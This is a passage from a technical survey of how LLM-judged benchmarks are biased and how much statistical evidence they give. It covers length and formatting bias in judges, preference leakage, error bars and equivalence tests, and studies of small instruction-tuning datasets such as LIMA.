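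$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The function $\mathrm{logistic}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside it work as follows:

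- The model term is the difference in general quality between the two models, as the judge sees it.
- The length term compares the two responses, $z_m$ and $z_b$. Dividing the difference in length by its standard deviation puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function flattens it, so that each further paragraph counts for less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affected the verdicts for this pair of models.
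- The prompt term allows for difficulty. $\gamma_x$ is how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let some models do relatively better on hard prompts.

The corrected win rate leaves out the length term and averages over all the prompts:

$$\mathrm{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose that, for one prompt, the model term is −0.4, the length term +0.6 and the prompt term 0. The judge prefers the tested model with probability logistic(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, the probability falls to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the apparent win becomes a loss.

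With the correction, the same GPT-4 model scores 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed, so the gap shrinks from 41 points to about 10. The correction also changed AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short responses, rose 20 places, and Guanaco 13B, a fine-tuned model that writes longer ones, fell 12. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer responses.

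The preference for longer responses is partly reasonable. Hu and colleagues argue that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information, which a user may well want. They instead compare each response with a baseline response of similar length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a choice to compare models as if their responses were equally long.

Neither method adjusts for other aspects of style. Dubois and colleagues list preferences for bulleted lists and for the judge's own writing among the remaining biases, and note that researchers could add such features to the regression. Chatbot Arena has done this for human votes since 2024, with rankings that adjust for length, headings, lists and bold text. But a regression on style cannot supply information about correctness that the original verdicts lacked, so if the judge overlooked the baker's dropped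 rolls, the adjustment will not correct that mistake.

### When the judge is related to the training data

A judge may have the same preferences as the model that wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of responses. Then they compared the trained models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama in turn as the judge.

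The preference leakage score measures a judge's bias toward its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and in 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, and the 60% under its own teacher is 20% higher than that in relative terms. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, so its excess is also 20%. The score is the average of the two students' excesses, which here is 20%.

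| Pair of teachers | Score, Mistral students | Score, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row may be less reassuring than it looks, because a score near zero means only that two judges agree about two students. They would also agree if they shared a bias.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to neutralize their style while keeping their content, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the teacher behind a response 82% of the time. Maths questions showed the least bias, as one would expect where the answer is definite.

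The bias weakens as the judge and teacher become less closely related. It was 8.9% when the judge came from the same series of models as the teacher, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same developer. It was also smaller, at 5.2%, when the teacher only labelled which of two responses was better and the student learned from those labels.

This bias cannot explain LIMA's win over Alpaca. People wrote nearly all of LIMA's training responses, while OpenAI's Davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's, so with GPT-4 as the judge, the bias would, if anything, slightly favor Alpaca. It is more likely to affect results for small datasets that a model wrote or selected, especially if the judge comes from the same developer. The ChatGPT-selected subset of Alpaca is one example. However, Li and colleagues did not test the selection of instruction data, and their result for preference labels suggests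 that the bias is weaker when a model chooses examples than when it writes them.

A judge's favoritism may not change the ranking of models that differ widely in quality. When Mistral Large was the judge on AlpacaEval, it gave itself a 45.5% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 32.7% from a GPT-4 judge. Dubois and colleagues report that it still ranked itself below both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A bias of 20% matters much more between two student models of similar ability.

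### Are newer judges less swayed?

Newer models are much better at recognizing a correct response. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs of responses in which style gives little help. GPT-4o attempted hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and the researchers kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. From these they made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The two responses are similar in tone and layout because GPT-4o wrote both.

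With the Arena-Hard instructions, GPT-4o chose correctly on 57% of the pairs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so on 81% at its highest setting. Judges tended to score about as well as they did when solving the same problems themselves. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same benchmark with its own scoring procedure. GPT-4o scored 67%, GPT-5.4 scored 81%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 96%.

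The responses in each JudgeBench pair look alike, though, so the benchmark does not test what a judge does when the wrong response looks better. GPT-4o could presumably solve most of the GSM8K problems on which it preferred the LIMA model's responses. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should consider style only when both responses follow the instructions and are equally correct. A high score on their benchmark shows that a judge is able to apply this rule, but the judge may still favor style over correctness in practice.

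*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated the effect of formatting by giving judges two versions of the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The figures below are the share of verdicts for one version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the first. The test for length bias had judges compare a response with an expanded version almost three times as long.

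| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown is just easier to read. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two annotators are too few to establish what readers prefer, but most of the judges chose markdown much more often than they did. GPT-4o is the oldest of the five judges and the least biased towards markdown, so the bias has not simply faded as models improved.

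The two 2026 studies appear to disagree about length. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. Those judges include all five of Soumik's, and one of the five, Llama-3.3, strongly favored the expanded responses in Soumik's test. The methods explain at least part of the difference. Norman and colleagues used existing MT-Bench responses, which differ in quality as well as length, while Soumik's pairs differ mainly in length. Soumik's design is therefore better for testing whether padding can win votes, and whether it can depends on the judge. However, when the shorter response was incomplete because it had been truncated, all five judges chose the full version at least 88% of the time.

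Better instructions make model judges agree somewhat more with humans. When Soumik had the judges score five criteria, reason step by step and see each pair in both orders, agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Soumik's judges all date from 2024 and 2025. Norman and colleagues included newer judges but measured only the effects of position and length, not formatting. Neither study shows whether a 2026 judge would still choose the LIMA model's answers on GSM8K.

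### Agreement with human preference

The main defence of model judges is that they rank assistants much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.94 before the correction for length and 0.98 after it. This is a strong argument for using model judges when a developer wants to know which assistant users will like.

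Agreement on single pairs is lower. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched the experts' choice on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, leaving out those on which the experts called a tie. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which judge and experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. A kappa of 0 therefore means the judge did no better than luck, and 1 means it always agreed with the experts. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop from 85% agreement, which would give a kappa of 0.70 if A and B were equally likely to win. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from including the ties.

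A judge that matched human preference perfectly could still reward style over correctness if people do. Dubois and colleagues themselves warn that Chatbot Arena's voters may attend to surface features more than to facts. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight leading models on Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge, with their rankings on Chatbot Arena and two collections of tests with known answers, HELM and LiveBench. Arena-Hard agreed more with the voters than with either collection. Its correlation was 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, while HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. Eight models is a small sample, however.

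The high correlations also come from comparing models of very different ability. In March 2024, AlpacaEval's leaderboard ranged from Baichuan 13B, with a corrected win rate of 2.1%, to GPT-4. A judge can rank most of such a list correctly even if it strongly favors length or formatting. A fair test of small datasets must compare assistants built on the same pretrained model. These assistants share much of their knowledge, so more of the difference between them may lie in how their responses look. The two versions of Llama-3 8B that GPT-4o compared on GSM8K were such a pair.

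## Are the test sets large and independent enough to compare the models?

Even a judge that always recognized the better response could rank two assistants in the wrong order, because it would see their responses to only a few hundred prompts. Those prompts might favor one assistant by chance, resemble its training data, or leave out tasks it does badly.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the researchers could have used. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error estimates how far that share typically falls from the model's score on the whole pool:

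$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The formula works for any proportion, including a win rate.

In the LIMA study, LIMA's responses matched or beat GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.43 \times 0.57/300}$, or 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 5.6 points either way, from about 37% to 49%. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses and rated half of them excellent. With only 50 responses, the interval is 14 points either way, from 36% to 64%.

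AIME, a maths contest, is smaller still. It has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a model that solves 15 scores 50%, plus or minus 18 points. The formula fails near the top of the scale, giving an interval from 79% to 101% for 27 correct answers and no uncertainty at all for 30. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. For 27 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%.

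These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated under that assumption. Judged tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. MT-Bench produces 160 scores from 80 questions and their follow-ups, and Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts cover 500 prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

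### Comparing models on the same prompts

Researchers can get narrower confidence intervals by giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point difference is stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students took the same exam.

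Suppose model A answers 180 of 300 questions correctly and model B answers 198, a lead of 6 points. If the models had answered different questions, the interval would be 7.7 points either way, and the lead could be luck. But suppose they answered the same ones, and B got 24 right that A missed while missing 6 that A got right. With $d$ as the share of questions on which exactly one model is right (here 10%) and $\Delta$ as the lead, the standard error is

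$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

The interval shrinks to 3.5 points either way, and the lead is clear. Pairing helps more when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions more often.

A preference comparison is already paired, since the judge sees both responses to each prompt. The same formula applies if $\Delta$ is the share of wins minus the share of losses and $d$ is the share of prompts without a tie. When crowd workers judged the responses in the LIMA study, LIMA led Alpaca by 27 points, led DaVinci003 by 9 and trailed Bard by 9, each with an interval of about 10 points either way. Their votes show that LIMA beat Alpaca, but leave it uncertain whether LIMA was better than DaVinci003 or worse than Bard.

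Scores also vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that in paired comparisons, this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several responses to each question reduces it. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models typically need to differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing or averaging. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

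Averaging over repeated attempts still leaves the uncertainty from having few questions, even with a thousand attempts at each of 30 contest problems. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that using ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under another set of plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

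### Showing that two models are equal

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could be zero or almost 19 points. A study with few enough prompts will find no significant difference between almost any two models, so finding none is poor evidence that a small dataset is as good as a large one.

An equivalence test deals with this problem by assuming that the models differ until the data show otherwise. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then calculate an interval for the true difference, usually a 90% interval, and call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One rules out that the small-data model is worse by more than the margin, and the other that it is better by more than the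 margin. The sufficiency claim needs only the first test, because it would still hold if the small-data model were better, and the saturation claim also needs a margin.

A difference between two scores can be statistically significant yet small enough to treat the scores as practically equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well language models solve puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Twelve models passed the equivalence test. Four of them also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

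Small margins require many questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates the number needed for an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal models are equivalent within a margin $m$:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh studied compressed models, which developers shrink to save memory and often advertise as nearly identical to the originals. In the typical comparison, only one of the two models was right on 12% of questions. At that rate, a test of whether the compressed model matches its original within a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none stated a margin in advance.

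The formula requires many prompts for preference tests because judges usually choose a winner rather than declare a tie. Crowd workers chose one on 79% of prompts when they compared LIMA with Alpaca. At that rate, a test with 300 prompts could reliably show only that a model's win and loss rates are within about 13 points of each other. If ties count as half a win, its win rate could be anywhere from 44% to 56%.

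Error bars also miss some kinds of variation. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh also compared two compression methods that each use a small sample of text for calibration, and changing the sample reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons. Training adds variation too, and researchers who fine-tune only one model on each dataset cannot tell how much a second run would have changed the result.

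### Overlap between training and test data

All these intervals are valid only if the test prompts are a representative sample of the requests that matter. The two groups of researchers who wrote prompts for LIMA's training and test sets both drew on their own interests and those of their friends. Zhou and colleagues say in a footnote that the groups had significant contact beforehand, which led to "certain shared priors that can be observed in the data".

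This probably helped LIMA somewhat. If both groups had similar ideas about what people ask an assistant, LIMA was trained on requests much like those in the test, while Alpaca was trained on machine-generated ones. Of the 50 responses that the researchers graded themselves, 43 were to prompts with a training example in a related format. The contact does not mean that LIMA was trained on the answers, and the researchers could hardly have made its examples more helpful without also making them more like real requests. But the contact still makes the win over Alpaca weaker evidence of how the two models would do on prompts from people outside the two groups. The 70 test prompts from Reddit avoid this problem, but with so few, the interval for the lead over Alpaca would extend about 20 points either way.

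Tests with known answers can also overlap with training data. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on LIMA's examples with models trained on other small datasets. The researchers planned to include HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Some of its passages come from wikiHow, which is also one of LIMA's sources. The researchers found several articles in both HellaSwag and LIMA, including ones on getting a free room upgrade in Las Vegas and teaching a child to use scissors. The model trained on LIMA's data scored suspiciously well, and they left HellaSwag out of their main comparison.

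Pretraining may also have included those articles, but that would help every model built on the same base, while the overlap with LIMA's examples helps only the model trained on them. Even without shared articles, 200 examples in wikiHow's style could make wikiHow passages easier to continue. This problem does not always favor small datasets, because large ones have more opportunities to overlap with a test. A thousand examples are also few enough to check by hand.

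AlpacaEval may give the opposite advantage, to models trained on Alpaca or a subset of it, because its prompts may resemble their training data. Dubois and colleagues describe the prompts as representative of what people typed into a public Alpaca demo, and the largest group comes from the test set for Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca's training data.

### Few prompts on many subjects

Chat test sets cover many kinds of request, which leaves only a few prompts for each.

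| Test | Contents | Barely tests |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 80 from Vicuna | Difficult problems, long conversations, safety |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with follow-ups, ten each in writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and humanities | Any one subject in depth, conversations beyond two turns, safety |
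| Arena-Hard | 500 user prompts, two from each of 250 topics, mostly technical | Everyday requests, conversations, languages other than English |

MT-Bench has only ten math questions, so it can reveal only very large differences in mathematical ability. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it also largely neglects safety. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* describes AlpacaEval's prompts as mainly simple instructions and invites others to contribute harder ones and safety tests. The software's documentation, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca_eval*, adds that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause.

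In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench missed a large difference between two models. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 selected conversations and, separately, on their full dataset, which contained 77 times as much text. The two models scored 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which by itself would strongly support small datasets, but they scored 37.3% and 47.1% on MMLU. MMLU has thousands of questions, so sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The pretrained model had already scored 35.2% on MMLU, so the small dataset added only about 2 points. Zheng and colleagues observe that it quickly taught the model the style that GPT-4 prefers.

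Adding more chat test sets provides limited extra evidence because some of them share prompts. Chen and colleagues warned in their study of Alpaca subsets that a single test set might not cover enough kinds of instruction, so they combined four: Self-Instruct, Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM. The first three also supply 488 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, or 61%. If a model does well on these sets and then on AlpacaEval, the AlpacaEval result is only partly new evidence.

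### Why leaderboards are easier

One argument for small judged tests is that AlpacaEval closely reproduces Chatbot Arena's ranking. Li and colleagues report that Arena-Hard agrees with Chatbot Arena on 98.6% of model pairs when both are adjusted for style. Their measure gives no credit for a pair that either test cannot separate. A few hundred prompts can apparently be enough to rank the models on a leaderboard.

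The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues built another test from 250 demanding prompts in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's. With 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random, the correlation was 0.46.

Two rankings can correlate closely even when the scores of individual models are very uncertain. Li and colleagues therefore also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, separability was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for AlpacaEval and only 22.6% for MT-Bench, although MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) obtained lower figures, 80% for Arena-Hard and 73% for AlpacaEval.

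Models that differ widely are easier to rank. The number of questions needed falls with the square of the gap, so if detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, detecting a 30-point difference takes about ten. The judge is also more reliable on such pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human experts rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

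Research on small datasets usually compares closely matched models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on several datasets and measured each model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT rated highest | 2.69% |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 2.74% |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74% |
| The 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses | 3.16% |

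The four scores differ by less than half a point, or fewer than four prompts out of 805. The 95% interval around each score could extend as far as one point either way. These scores do not justify ranking the four datasets or concluding that they are equivalent. GPT-4 Turbo beats all four models so often that comparisons with it provide little information about how the models compare with each other.

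Comparing the fine-tuned models directly is more informative. On 1,030 prompts from five other test sets, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest responses in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%. This 18-point lead has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although it could still reflect a stylistic bias in GPT-4's judgments.

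Testing many datasets also increases the risk that some models will appear to differ only by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns of this multiple comparisons problem when every pair of models is tested separately. With ten equally good models, about two of the 45 pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of several models with a correction for this and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant.

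## Do the gains survive tests with known answers?

Several research groups have tested the same fine-tuned models with both preference comparisons and benchmarks that have known answers, and the two often rank the models differently. Some models that judges liked had learned no new facts and solved no more problems than before fine-tuning. But in some experiments, a thousand examples raised benchmark scores as much as fifty thousand did.

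### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its responses. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a mixture of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and public chat servers.

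Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The 71 workers compared responses to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and a majority of three workers decided each comparison. Like LIMA's 43% against GPT-4, the 70% includes ties.

The same models did no better than the base models on MMLU or on HumanEval, a coding test, and training on more of the data did not help. Their scores fell on Natural Questions, which consists of short factual questions about subjects covered by Wikipedia. The researchers also trained models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that benchmark. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions in percent. ChatGPT scored 31.

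| Base model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT data | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Some of these differences may come from format. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly. The targeted examples had answers a few words long, as the benchmark expects, while the broad data trained the models to write like a chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Scores on MMLU did not improve either, and format is a less likely explanation there because each prompt included five solved examples showing what an answer should look like.

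The crowd workers probably missed many errors because the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style so well. One published response explains how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Like ChatGPT's response, it opens with an overview, lists the differences and ends with a summary, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate, which few crowd workers could have known. The researchers had left coding prompts out of the human comparison because judging the answers requires expertise, but so does judging answers on many other subjects.

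They directly measured how closely models imitated ChatGPT's style at three training set sizes. For comparison, they measured how closely a second ChatGPT response to the same prompt matched the first.

| Feature of the response | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
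| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Some parts of style take more data to learn than others. The models needed no more than 20 million tokens to sound authoritative, but much more to learn when ChatGPT would write a list. Even the smallest training set in this comparison had more than 25 times as much text as LIMA's.

This study is often cited against small datasets, but it also partly supports the saturation claim. As the researchers added imitation data, ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 soon levelled off, and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Larger base models improved on both kinds of test. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has, which is close to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. For a team with a thousand good conversations, the study implies that a high rating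 is weak evidence of its model's knowledge, and that collecting another hundred thousand conversations might not add much.

The researchers did not train a model on a small curated set, so they could not compare such a set with their larger ones. They note that ChatGPT's pretraining data may have included some of the benchmark questions, which would make the gap between ChatGPT and the imitation models look wider than it is.

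### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each of twelve instruction datasets. They tested each model on knowledge, reasoning, coding and multilingual benchmarks, and measured its AlpacaEval win rate against Davinci-003. Some results follow, in percent except for length.

| Training data | Average response length in the data (tokens) | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
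|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 (academic language tasks) | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Open Assistant (human-written conversations) | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT (shared chatbot conversations) | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

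A developer who chose by win rate would pick the Open Assistant model, whose win rate is 52 points higher than the CoT model's. But the Open Assistant model solves 15% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, about the same as the base model, while the CoT model solves 40%. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that Wang and colleagues used only about 200 of the questions. A 25-point gap is still far too large to be chance with a sample of that size.

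GPT4-Alpaca uses the same prompts as Alpaca, with new responses from GPT-4 that are on average two and a half times as long as the originals. The new responses raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, but added only 2 points on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K.

Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. Its correlations with MMLU and GSM8K, calculated from the published scores for the twelve datasets, are each only about 0.2. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting words, and they are probably right. A model trained on Flan's very short answers is likely to respond to a request for travel advice with a sentence or less, and a person would dislike that too. The win rate does measure something users care about, but it is very weak evidence of whether a model can do arithmetic.

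The researchers also asked 18 experts whether each model response to 332 prompts was acceptable by itself, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. Their judgments gave a different result from AlpacaEval for two of the models. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of human-written and GPT-written data. The other had 65 billion and was trained only on the human-written part.

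| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, human and GPT data | 44.8 | 25.0 | 48.6 |
| 65B, human data only | 60.4 | 60.0 | 43.4 |

AlpacaEval ranked the small model higher, but the experts found the large model's responses acceptable more often. So human judges don't necessarily favor style over correctness. Much depends on who they are and whether they are told to look for errors.

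Wang and colleagues disagree with Gudibande and colleagues, finding that imitation data can improve a model considerably if it covers a wide range of skills. In their experiments, ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by 7 points, whereas Gudibande and colleagues saw no gain from a similar mixture. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues gave the models no solved examples on MMLU. Without examples, a base model can lose marks for not answering in the expected form, and any instruction data would help with that. The lack of examples would not explain ShareGPT's gain on GSM8K, where the prompts included them.

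All twelve datasets were far larger than LIMA's, so the experiment did not test whether a thousand examples would suffice. It does show that content can matter more than size. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 examples each from CoT and Flan V2, and the model trained on CoT scored twice as high on GSM8K as the one trained on Flan V2.

### Accuracy as a power law

To find out how much data a task needs, Raghavendra and colleagues trained the same base models on progressively larger samples of one dataset, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000. They did this for math, two-step questions, coding and instruction following. In each case accuracy roughly followed a power law:

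$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy in percent and $D$ is the number of training examples. $a$ is the accuracy the curve gives for a single example, and a larger $b$ means accuracy rises more slowly. Using ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/b}$. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 1.35.

The next table applies the published constants for Llama-3 8B. The accuracies are points on the fitted curves, not individual measurements.

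| Training data and test | Effect of 10 times the data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, tested on GSM8K | × 1.35 | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500) |
| SubQA, tested on SubQA | × 1.34 | 21% | 28% | 32% (2,700) |
| StarCoder exercises, tested on HumanEval+ | × 1.10 | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) |
| Conifer, tested on IFEval | × 1.21 | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) |
| Dolly, tested on IFEval | × 1.12 | 38% | 43% | 48% (10,000) |

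On GSM8K, a thousand examples get the model about three quarters of the way to its score with 7,500. The remaining 14 points are a large loss for anyone who needs correct answers, and the score shows no sign of levelling off as examples are added. The claim that gains saturate therefore fails on this task, although the early examples do add much more than the later ones.

The formula describes only the range the researchers tested. It gives an accuracy of zero with no examples, although a base model can already solve some problems. The GSM8K curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples, so real accuracy must start to level off before that. The fit is also rough in places. For SubQA, the curve gives 28% at 1,000 examples, while the model in the researchers' comparison with LIMA's data scored 36%. The SubQA test had only 100 questions, so this gap could be chance.

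A rising score could still mean that the model was only getting better at the answer format. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of Llama-3 models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each wrong math answer for formatting errors (not setting out the steps and final answer as the training data did), arithmetic errors and reasoning errors, and could mark more than one. Arithmetic and reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set, while formatting errors levelled off at around 100 examples. Reasoning errors on SubQA also kept falling after formatting errors had levelled off.

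This is the clearest evidence that a small dataset can make a model look fully trained when it isn't. A model trained on 100 examples lays out its solution to a problem like the baker's just as a fully trained model would, but it is much more likely to get the number of bags wrong.

The researchers add that total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. For math, $r^2$ was 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for formatting, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This comparison adds little because each figure appears to rest on only four versions of the model, including the base. The error counts at each size are more convincing.

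For GSM8K and SubQA, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Memorized test questions probably do not explain the GSM8K result, because accuracy rose similarly on GSM1k, a separate set of comparable problems. But because the model was trained on the same kind of question used in the test, the experiment does not show that adding 7,500 varied chat examples would improve math. It also does not measure how this training affected the model's other abilities.

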